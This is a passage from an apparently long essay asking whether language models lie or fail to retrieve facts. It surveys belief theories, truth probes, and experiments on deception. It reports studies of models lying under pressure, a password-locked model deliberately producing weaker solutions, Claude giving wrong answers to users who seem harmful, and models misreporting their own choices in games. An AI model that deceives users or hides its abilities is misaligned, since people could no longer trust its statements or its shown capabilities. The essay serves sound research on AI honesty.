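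Elga and Rayo can reply that a good table's rows should be fine enough to account for as much behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe that behaviour systematically. The Toronto row is unnecessary, because a single row containing "Paris", together with the user's instruction, predicts a wrong answer. It also predicts that the model will name another wrong city if the user rules out Toronto. Separate rows for answering and checking are easier to justify. Davidson and colleagues found the same difference between the two tasks for invented diseases, share prices and basketball scores, so the division supports predictions about untested facts.

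Norby could still say that the experimental finding provides the whole explanation and "fragment" is just a name for it. That may be true, but it doesn't matter here, because whether the model lied depends on whether it could use the right information when it answered, and the finding bears on that whatever we call it.

Calculations cause a different problem. On Stalnaker's version of fragmentation, each fragment contains all the logical consequences of the information in it. Bjerring and Tang show that anyone with some premises and the relevant rules of inference in one fragment would then know every conclusion that follows, however complicated the proof. On this view, if GPT-4 had the rules of multiplication available when it claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, it also had the correct product, 9685. It is far more plausible that GPT-4 had the rules but hadn't worked out the product.

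Elga and Rayo favour a version like Stalnaker's, but their tables don't depend on it. A row can instead list only what the model can use immediately, so it could include the rules without the product.

### The belief that best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists think that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief helps to predict. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman similarly proposed that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. On this view, the Suez answer and the verdict are evidence of the model's belief rather than the belief itself, as are any timelines the model writes or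 ages it calculates.

The test covers desires as well as beliefs, so we can also use it to assess whether the model is lying. Suppose the model believes that the canal opened in 1869 and wants people to think it opened in 1859. It should then say "yes" when someone asks whether the canal opened in 1859, but it says "no". To keep the hypothesis, we would have to assume that the model wants to mislead people who ask open questions but not people who ask it to check a claim. A liar might do this to avoid being caught, but we would need other evidence of that strategy. A simpler hypothesis, that the model tries to give correct dates but can't always retrieve them, predicts both replies. An interpretationist should therefore treat the contradiction as some evidence that the model isn't lying, even though it first made us suspect a lie.

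It is harder to say which belief the model has, because that depends on how much weight each kind of behaviour gets. Suppose the model answers 1859 to the open question but uses 1869 in nine other tasks. Counting each kind of task once favours 1869. But if users ask the open question more often than they set the other nine tasks combined, a belief in 1859 predicts more of what the model says. Interpretationism doesn't obviously favour either way of counting.

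Smith and colleagues describe two further obstacles. First, we know roughly what animals want, so we can infer what they believe from what they do, but we are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes. Second, the most convincing sign of deceit is behaviour that contradicts what someone has said, and in an ordinary conversation a model only produces text. When two of its statements conflict, it isn't obvious what evidence would show which one it believes.

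Smith and colleagues think it may help to study models that take actions, such as coding agents. For example, if an agent says that the canal opened in 1859 but schedules its bicentenary for 2069, the schedule is evidence that it uses the correct year, 1869, when planning. Even then, there may be no complete answer to what the model believes. In their example, a man who has left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

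### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's responses to many different requests. They gave nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details from a US health survey;
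- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf;
- whether the average outcome of a social science experiment was higher in one condition than in the other.

The researchers asked for 16 responses to each case: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was simply whether to act, for instance by screening the patient. The other 12 came with stated terms: a minimum probability for acting, how bad one kind of mistake was relative to another, or the payoffs of a bet.

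Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, with $a_j = 1$ for "yes", they used the formula

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Since $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply it does so. After estimating these from one set of cases, the researchers turned to new ones. There they inferred $z$ from the probability and the ratings and used it to predict the decisions, then did the same in reverse.

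A single degree of belief can produce replies that seem to conflict. Suppose a model assigns probability $z = 0.15$ to a patient being ill and is offered a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when $z > 1/(r+1)$. To maximize its expected score, the model should accept when $r = 9$, where the threshold is 10%, and decline when $r = 4$, where the threshold is 20%. Similarly, a model can state its best guess and then reject it as probably wrong without changing its degree of belief.

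The predictions were good for the most capable models. They correctly ordered pairs of cases with different responses about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose decisions depended more on the wording. These models often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt presented the choice as a bet, even when the terms were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in the most capable models.

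For the strongest models, the formula's predictions remained accurate for a type of decision, or a whole domain, that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This makes it less likely that the formula worked only because it was flexible enough to fit any behaviour. When the researchers used two numbers for each case instead of one, the predictions hardly changed. That is some evidence against fragmentation in these tasks, since a second number should have helped if the models had used different information for stating probabilities and for making decisions.

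The experiment tests judgements under uncertainty, not the difference between recall and recognition. Every prompt named the possibility to be judged and supplied evidence about it, and none asked for a name or date from memory. Giving any of the 16 responses is therefore more like the verifier's task than the generator's. A model could have a consistent degree of belief in each claim it sees and still be unable to recall the same facts when asked an open question. To learn whether the Suez answer and its rejection come from one belief, researchers would need to add open questions and see whether a single number still predicted the replies.

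The results weaken the view that "belief" is never a useful word for language models, but Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the model. Researchers usually measure people's degrees of belief by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Researchers can, however, observe and alter everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

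Sceptics say that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth about many things, and a model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They set four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

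- **accuracy:** the state generally distinguishes true claims from false ones on subjects the model should know about;
- **coherence:** its markings are logically consistent, so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as true;
- **uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects;
- **use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

Suppose researchers find a state that marks "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" as false while the model is judging that statement. The state might be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model evidently uses it for checking. But if the state is absent when the model answers the open question, or is present without affecting the answer, the model doesn't use it for answering. The state is then like a belief only for checking, which is the same result the access table gave.

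The use standard also suggests how a lie would differ from a retrieval failure. A liar uses the truth in order to avoid it, so if the model is lying, changing its internal record of the opening date should change its answer. In a retrieval failure, the model doesn't use the record to answer, so changing it should make little difference.

If a model states that "7+8=15" but its internal state marks the claim as false, that state fails the standard of accuracy. A state that marks two incompatible opening years for the same bridge as true fails the standard of coherence. Probes have so far had trouble finding states that meet all four standards. If no state does, Herrmann and Levinstein think it probably won't be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

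Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. But a model could represent the date 1869 and never act on it, so representation alone doesn't settle what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also examine whether models have dispositions to act.

### A belief for each conversation, or none at all

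Perhaps beliefs belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times and give five probability estimates after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which reasoning came before them. Conversations with the same model therefore start from much the same information but can arrive at different beliefs.

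This makes verdicts harder to use as evidence. A verdict from a fresh conversation is a bit like the opinion of a colleague who had the same training as the speaker. It shows what someone with that training can recognise, but it is only indirect evidence of what the speaker believed. A verdict from the same conversation avoids this problem, but the earlier answer may have influenced it. To show that the Suez answer was a lie, we would ideally have evidence from the conversation in which the model gave it, such as reasoning in which the model concluded that the canal opened in 1869 before telling the user 1859.

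Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for a more radical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, neither "1859" nor the later "no" is a claim, so the model has neither contradicted itself nor lied.

One could also hold that models make statements but have no beliefs. By Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty, a model without beliefs would be dishonest even when it said that Paris is the capital of France. The word "dishonest" would then be useless for telling good answers from bad ones, so it is better to call the model neither honest nor dishonest.

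The charge of negligence holds on all of these views except perhaps the most radical, because it doesn't depend on belief. The user still received a false date that the system could have detected. Even if the model's words mean nothing, the user will take them as a claim, and the developer who offers the model as a source of facts knows this.

Part of the charge of lying may still hold too. If the Suez model has no opening date available when it answers, it could still meet the weaker conditions that Carson and Shiffrin set. Whether it does depends largely on whether it can detect that it has no date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in the lottery test suggest that some models can detect such gaps at least sometimes. A model that detects one and still names a year without qualification is bluffing, unlike Lucille, who admitted that she couldn't recall the name.

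## Does the model register the falsehood while it is stating it?

On the standard account, a liar believes a statement is false while making it. The Suez model rejected the date 1859 after writing it, so the rejection alone doesn't show what happened while the model was writing. For more direct evidence, researchers look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell from the activations whether a statement is true.

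A probe that works isn't enough to show awareness. Suppose a teacher notices that a pupil's handwriting gets smaller whenever he gets a sum wrong. She can use this to find his mistakes, but it doesn't follow that he knows about them. To show that the Suez model registered the falsehood as it answered, researchers would need a signal that

- is present by the time the model writes "1859";
- concerns the falsity of that date, and not something that often accompanies falsity, such as a hard question;
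- affects the answer, so that changing the signal changes what the model writes.

The third condition is Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard. A retrieval failure would explain a signal that met only the first two conditions at least as well as a lie would.

### Probes that track truth, or something like it

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five subjects at a time and tested them on the sixth. The probes were fairly accurate, which suggested that they had found something more general than facts about one subject. But in these tests the model was reading statements that the researchers had supplied, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when it makes a claim of its own.

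Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four standards for belief, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes also did well on positive statements, but five of the six trained only on those did worse than chance on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that tracked truth would reverse its mark when "not" reverses the truth of the sentence. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to the training examples, the probes were still inaccurate on negated facts from science.

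They also tested a method that needs no labels, which Collin Burns and others proposed in 2022. For each statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, the method trains a probe $p$ to make this quantity small:

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Truth meets both conditions because exactly one of the two sentences is true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved very low values on these terms but sorted true from false with only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the worst possible score. The probes had found some feature other than truth that reverses with negation.

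Levinstein and Herrmann think the labelled method has a problem that more data won't easily fix. Researchers can only train on statements that everyone agrees are true or false, and among those, the true ones are also widely believed and appear in many textbooks. A probe could learn any of these properties and score equally well. The false date in the Suez answer, 1859, often appears alongside the canal, so a probe that tracked familiarity might mark it as true.

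Later probes have done better on some models, but not reliably. Such detectors are often measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher "false" score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on examples in which a prompt told a model to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on lies told in role-play. Other researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.964 for this kind of test. On Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues got 0.696 with a similar set-up, and 0.816 when they used only the activations at the end of each response. The probes did poorly on lies from a model trained to hide its goals.

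### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A probe can separate true from false statements just by detecting uncertainty, because a model is usually less sure of the false ones. To get closer to knowledge of a particular fact, researchers can ask whether the probe picks the right answer out of several candidates for the same question. Hadas Orgad and colleagues did this in 2024, using a probe to choose among 30 answers that a model had generated. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. If $S(q,a)$ is the score that some method gives to answer $a$ for question $q$, the model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

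$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher } S}{\text{number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

The researchers compared methods that use only the model's output probabilities with a probe that uses its activations. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times with random sampling. For 64% of the questions, none of these answers was right, so the researchers added the right one.

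On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best other method, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best other method was always the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. So the models were again better at verifying answers than at generating them, and their activations held more information than either verification or generation showed. Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" illustrate all three. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

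| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

With two other wrong candidates included, the three methods give $K$ values of 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8. Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express, and found them in 7.2% of questions. "Perfect" refers only to the order of the answers. The probe gave even the top answer less than a 50% chance of being right, and gave plain "Volvo" 8%.

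These results don't show that Gemma registered that "BMW" was false while stating it. The probe read the activations after the model had processed both the question and a complete candidate answer, so it measured the model's internal recognition of correct answers, and the researchers had often supplied the right answer. If anything, the finding counts against lying, because a neutral question gave the model no reason to hide that Volvo Buses makes the bus, and it still failed to name the company in 1,000 attempts.

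### Confident contradictions are rare

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked directly at cases where a model's output and a probe disagree. Asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model gave a high probability to "yes", while a probe on its activations favoured "no". Some researchers had likened such cases to deception, as if the model knew the answer and said something else. Liu and colleagues divided them into three kinds:

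- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, but the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output is better on some questions and the probe on others.

They kept "deception" in inverted commas because a confident contradiction doesn't prove that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another, although deception in that sense would require one.

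They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs in every case, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 20. On two of the sets, BoolQ (general questions) and SciQ (science questions), the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other confidently. Most of the probes' advantage came from being less confident when they were likely to be wrong. Combining the probe and the output was often more accurate than using either alone. On SciQ, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. If the output merely suppressed what the probe had found, combining the two shouldn't have improved on the probe alone.

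Only the third set, CREAK, produced many apparent cases of deception. On it, the models' outputs were right 51.1% and 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance, while the probes reached 63.5% and 71.0%. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed these results, and a badly posed question seems a more likely cause than concealment. They also trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, as they had trained the probe. Its direct answers were then more accurate than the probe's, by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 points on SciQ, so some of the probe's apparent extra knowledge came from its training on labelled answers.

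The models are old and small, and they chose between two options instead of answering in their own words. Still, the categories are useful for claims that a model rejects. Confabulation is the internal counterpart of a guess that isn't labelled as one, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. The fault in such a guess is overconfidence, and the model's activations need not mark the date as false.

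### Before the first word

Few experiments measure activations while the model is answering and then change them, as the third condition requires. Roy, Misra and colleagues did both in *Detection Without Correction* (2026). They asked seven models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, 500 trivia questions. They then trained probes to predict wrong answers from the activations just before the first word of the answer and at the next four positions. Before the first word, the probes' AUROC was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it had fallen by the last position. For the smallest models, it stayed near chance throughout. In every model above 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did.

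A weak warning signal is sometimes present before the model answers, but it may only indicate that the question is hard. Similarly, a student's sinking feeling on reading an exam question needn't involve any judgement about the answer they then write.

Roy and colleagues next tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to push the model towards or away from some property. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any model. They suggest that either the signal accompanies errors without causing them, or intervening at a single layer and position was too crude.

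The result is also less decisive than it looks because the researchers counted only corrections. Steering a model away from error can't supply a fact that it never learned or can't retrieve. The steering might instead make the model hesitate, decline to answer or switch to a different wrong answer, and any of those changes would suggest that the signal affects what the model says. It is also odd that there were no corrections at all, since almost any disturbance should turn a few borderline errors into right answers. Kenneth Li and others reported in 2023 that steering towards truth improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On such questions, a model may already be able to retrieve both the right answer and a popular wrong one, which would make correction much easier than on trivia.

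*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports two internal mechanisms that carry information about whether an answer is true, and finds that activations reveal which one is in use. It calls this "self-awareness". But being able to tell from activations which mechanism a model is using doesn't show that the model is aware of it, just as being able to tell from the sound of an engine which gear a car is in doesn't show that the car is aware of its gears.

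Lies told on instruction look different inside a model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They translated each layer's activations into the words they most resembled, and found "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting markers between the question and the reply, before the model had written anything. When they switched off parts of the early and middle layers at those markers, the model often told the truth. Switching off 12 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one piece of text to another, cut false answers to about the model's error rate when it isn't asked to lie. With 20 heads off, a model that had called Jeff Bezos a line cook from New Orleans described him as the founder of Amazon.

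This comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because Huan and colleagues changed the answers by changing the computation behind them, but it doesn't fully meet them. Some of those heads may only carry the instruction to lie, and a model that can't use the instruction will answer normally, whether or not it had marked "Sydney" as false. The experiment does show that the model could give the true answer once the researchers removed the cause of the lie. The steering results show no sign of anything similar when a model gives an ordinary wrong answer to a neutral question.

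### The model with a password

The false solutions of Anthropic's password-locked model fall somewhere between an instructed lie and an ordinary error. Wang and colleagues trained this version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate Claude Sonnet 4's solutions when the prompt contained the password, and those of the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 otherwise. One problem required finding the largest prime factor of 511, which is 73. The model found it with the password, but without it the model arrived at 512 instead of 511 and gave 512 as the largest prime factor of 512, although 512 is even and so can't be prime.

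The researchers then showed solutions to the locked model in a separate context, still without the password, and had it score how likely each was to contain a false statement. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.87. Each problem contributed a right and a wrong solution, so the model couldn't do well just by recognising hard problems. It had to tell good working from bad, including working of a kind it had been trained to produce.

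The messages that the model wrote from the user's side are weaker evidence. In them, the model labeled 77% of wrong solutions as mistaken, but also 40% of right ones. At those rates, in a batch with equal numbers of each, about 66% of the solutions labeled mistaken would actually be wrong, compared with 50% of the whole batch. The model was also predicting what a user would write, and users complain about correct solutions too.

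Wang and colleagues consider three reasons the wrong solutions might not be straightforward lies. The model might believe them, it might have different beliefs in different contexts and no general one, or it might be confused while writing and miss errors it would normally recognise. An AUROC of 0.87 makes the first unlikely for many solutions. It isn't evidence against the third, because it measures what the model can recognise after the solution is finished. Wang and colleagues accept this, since their definition of lying doesn't require awareness at the time.

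The training gives some reason to take the third possibility seriously. The model learned to imitate a weaker model's working, which it could have done by solving each problem and then spoiling the solution. But it could also have learned to take the weaker model's shortcuts, which produce errors without anyone choosing them. Letting the model reason before it answered revealed little, since a judge model's AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.66 when it saw the reasoning as well as the solution.

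Other interventions show that the model kept its ability. The best combination of honesty training and prompting recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance, although neither included mathematics problems or the password. Adding random noise to the activations worked extremely well here, though it did little for honesty in the other test cases. This result is at least as consistent with a fragile habit of working badly as with deliberate concealment, because noise can disrupt a habit without providing any information about which answer is right.

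Another of Wang and colleagues' test cases offers better evidence that a model can internally represent the correct answer while stating a wrong one. Claude models that otherwise answered multiple-choice questions correctly gave wrong answers when the user seemed to want the information for harm. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers found an internal feature that responds to the correct option, and a detector built on it identified every lie. They used the feature only to classify answers, not to change them, so its effect on the model's choice is still unknown. Unlike in the Suez case, the model also had a reason to withhold the answer.

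### Taking it back in the same reply

A model sometimes states an answer and retracts it a few words later. The retraction doesn't prove that the model registered the error while stating the answer, because everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the text that follows. A model that writes "1859" and then "no, wait" may have registered the error only after writing the date, when it could assess the date as a verifier would.

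The best-known example is from 2025, when people asked chatbots for the seahorse emoji, which has never existed. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, but ChatGPT produced a string of other emojis and took each one back, with remarks like "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

The reply contains two kinds of false claim. The first is that the emoji exists, which is probably an honest error. Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may believe in it because many people do, or because so many other sea creatures have emojis. The second is "here you go", followed by the wrong symbol. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces a mechanism proposed by Brian Huang, in which a model builds an internal state resembling a word or symbol before writing it, and a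 final step converts that state into text. The model can combine "seahorse" and "emoji" into such a state, but no matching symbol exists, so the final step produces something else.

Huang's account is an explanation, not an experimental result. If he is right, the mistake happens at the end of the computation, and the model can register it only when the wrong symbol comes back as input. This would be similar to misspeaking, except that there is no right symbol for the model to correct itself with.

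The retraction also counts against an intention to mislead, since the user immediately learns that the claim is false. The later attempts are harder to excuse than the first. By the third "here you go", the model's own text contains two failures, so presenting the next symbol without a warning is at least careless.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, Anthropic describes a related behaviour it calls "answer thrashing". The description is in the chapter on the model's welfare, and another section covers emotion-related features that are active during thrashing and other reasoning difficulties. Even a clear sign of something like distress while a model struggled with an answer wouldn't meet the second condition for awareness of falsehood, because it wouldn't show which answer the model took to be false.

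## How can an experiment tell a lie from a failure of retrieval?

A model that lies and a model that fails to retrieve a fact can give the same answers. For example, both might wrongly say that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, then reject that date in a fresh conversation. But a lie depends on a reason to mislead, while a retrieval failure depends on the form of the question. The main way to tell them apart is therefore to change the incentive while keeping the question the same, then change the form of the question while keeping the incentive the same.

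### Two models and one brochure

In an invented example, a travel company's brochures say the canal opened in 1859. The experimenter asks a model either when the canal opened or whether it opened in 1859, and uses both questions in each of two conditions. In the neutral condition, the prompt contains only the question. In the pressured condition, the prompt also makes the model the company's spokesperson, talking to a customer who will want a refund if the brochure is wrong. The table gives the results for two models.

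| | Lying model answers 1859 | Lying model accepts 1859 | Non-retrieving model answers 1859 | Non-retrieving model accepts 1859 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 3% | 70% | 15% |
| Pressured | 85% | 80% | 72% | 17% |

In the full table, pressure raises the lying model's use of 1859 by about 80 percentage points for both open questions and verdicts, but it barely affects the non-retrieving model. Switching from an open question to a verdict cuts the non-retrieving model's use of 1859 by 55 points. An experimenter who compared only pressured answers with neutral verdicts would miss this difference, because both models would seem to state a date that they reject.

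Real experiments are harder to interpret because the pressured prompt may mention 1859, and a model can more easily repeat a date that is already in the text. A good control would mention the brochure but give the model no reason to defend it. The experimenter could also reward the model for giving the true date. A model that lied to protect the brochure should then say 1869, but a reward can't help a model that can't retrieve the date.

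A more basic difficulty is that an experimenter can vary only the motives someone has thought of. A model that misled only the people who asked open questions would look just like a model that failed to retrieve the answer. Such a motive is far-fetched for questions about canals, but less so for questions about the model's own behaviour.

### Pressured statements and neutral answers

Ren and colleagues apply the first half of this method to 1,500 examples in the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers. In one example, the model works for Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and a voter asks whether he kept a promise to cancel student debt. Other prompts ask the model to make up statistics, write disinformation, or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In one group, the prompt itself supplies the fact, so the model doesn't have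 to recall it, and a retrieval failure is unlikely to explain a false answer.

The benchmark records evasive replies separately from lies. Its "no belief" category also separates many errors of memory from lies, since a model that gives a different year each time it is asked has no settled answer to contradict.

The results below are for four of the roughly 30 models. The last column shows lies as a share of lies and honest statements combined.

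| Model | Lies | Honest statements | Evasive or no belief | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

The newest models tested are from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest, had the lowest lie rate, but it also made few clearly honest statements, and it lied in about half of the clear cases. The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so this model scores 87% largely because it had no settled view or avoided the question.

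This matters for the benchmark's best-known finding, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1), while honesty fell (−0.60). Larger models have settled beliefs about more questions, so they have more beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the correlation for honesty was still negative but weaker.

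They also ran most models ten times on each pressure prompt and counted a lie if any of the ten replies was a lie. Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. On this stricter measure, honesty had no correlation with computation when they excluded the cases without a belief. Ten runs also make a chance error more likely to appear. If a model gives some wrong answer 5% of the time whatever the prompt, it will give that answer at least once in 40% of sets of ten, but in only 14% of sets of three. The error will therefore usually be absent from the answers to three neutral questions, but it will often appear in ten pressured replies and be counted as a lie.

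Two further results suggest that motives matter. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with stronger preferences for honesty lied less often under pressure. There's no obvious reason why memory failures would vary with these preferences, though the same training could have affected both. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. An instruction can't supply a missing fact, but it can also raise the score by making a model more evasive.

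The comparison's main weakness is that it often changes the form of the question along with the incentive. Researchers ask for the fact directly in the neutral version, but in the pressured version they may ask the model to write a press statement or finish a misleading draft. A model might repeat a falsehood in a draft because of the text before it, much as GPT-4 invented factors to support a hasty "No". To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers would need to request the same piece of writing without giving the model a reason to lie.

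The test misses claims like the Suez answer, which a model makes without pressure and then rejects. The non-retrieving model in the brochure example says 1859 in both conditions, so the benchmark would usually record either an honest statement or no belief.

### The same question with a harmful purpose

Wang and colleagues vary the form of the question much less in their test of how Claude answers users who seem to intend harm. They give Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same multiple-choice options in neutral and harmful contexts, so it has the same help in recognising the right answer in both. They keep the questions that it answers correctly in the neutral context and wrongly in the harmful one.

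This selection alone could produce apparent lies. On a question with two options, a model that guesses will be right first and wrong second a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also sampled 20 neutral answers to each question and required at least 75% to be correct. A model guessing between two options would reach that level about 2% of the time. For a model modified to be more honest, they counted an answer as honest if the model's accuracy with the harmful context was less than 20 percentage points below the original model's neutral accuracy.

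A retrieval failure is a poor explanation for these errors, because the model reliably chooses the right option until the user's purpose changes. The test can't show how often Claude lies in general, because it includes only questions Claude got wrong under pressure. Claude often refuses harmful requests, so the researchers also started its reply with an opening bracket, which effectively forced it to choose an option. They take no position on whether a wrong answer is better than a right one when the model can't refuse.

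The purpose of the question evidently affects the model's answer, but it is less clear that the model answers wrongly in order to mislead. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of a similar test, in which the user said that a wrong answer would make a harmful project fail and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted the user to believe the answer would be unlikely to add that. Perhaps Gemma was trying to refuse while still giving a letter as instructed. Or perhaps it was trying to deceive but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer, which a more capable model might be able to do.

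### Misreporting a choice it has just made

A failure of memory is easier to rule out when the fact is something the model has just done. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play games in which each player chooses A or B and the two choices together determine the points. In the basic version, the model chose first and then wrote a message to the other player, who hadn't chosen yet. A model that had picked A might write that it had picked B. The prompts didn't tell the models to deceive anyone.

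The researchers varied whether a false message could benefit the sender. In the basic game, one player's gain was the other's loss. In another version, every outcome was worth zero points, and in a third, the recipient had already chosen when the message arrived. Each model played each version 144 times.

Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice more often when the message could still affect the other player than when it came too late. The same number misreported it more often in the competitive game than in the game worth nothing, though this difference held for only four models after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced false messages in eight models.

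These comparisons are close to the ideal experiment. The model's choice is in the conversation, and the request for a message stays much the same while the usefulness of a falsehood changes. General confusion about its choice wouldn't explain why a model was more accurate when lying was pointless. But bluffing is a normal part of many games, so the results may reveal little about how a model treats someone who trusts it for facts. Taylor and Bergen define deception by its usefulness and don't claim that the models have intentions. The models, which include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 3, are also fairly old.

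### Contradictions without any pressure

All these tests need a neutral or unrewarding condition for comparison. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* challenges the assumption that a model answers honestly in a neutral condition. A model with some objective of its own might lie even when nobody gives it a reason, so the researchers looked for deception in ordinary logic puzzles.

Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether the first person can contact the last. If Ann can contact Bob and Bob can contact Cem, then Ann can contact Cem, but contact doesn't automatically work in reverse and no other links exist. The answer is yes if the facts form a complete chain from the first person to the last, and no if one link is missing. After a puzzle with a missing link, the researchers asked a shorter question in the same conversation that depended on the same missing link. They tested 16 models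 on puzzles with 3 to 80 people.

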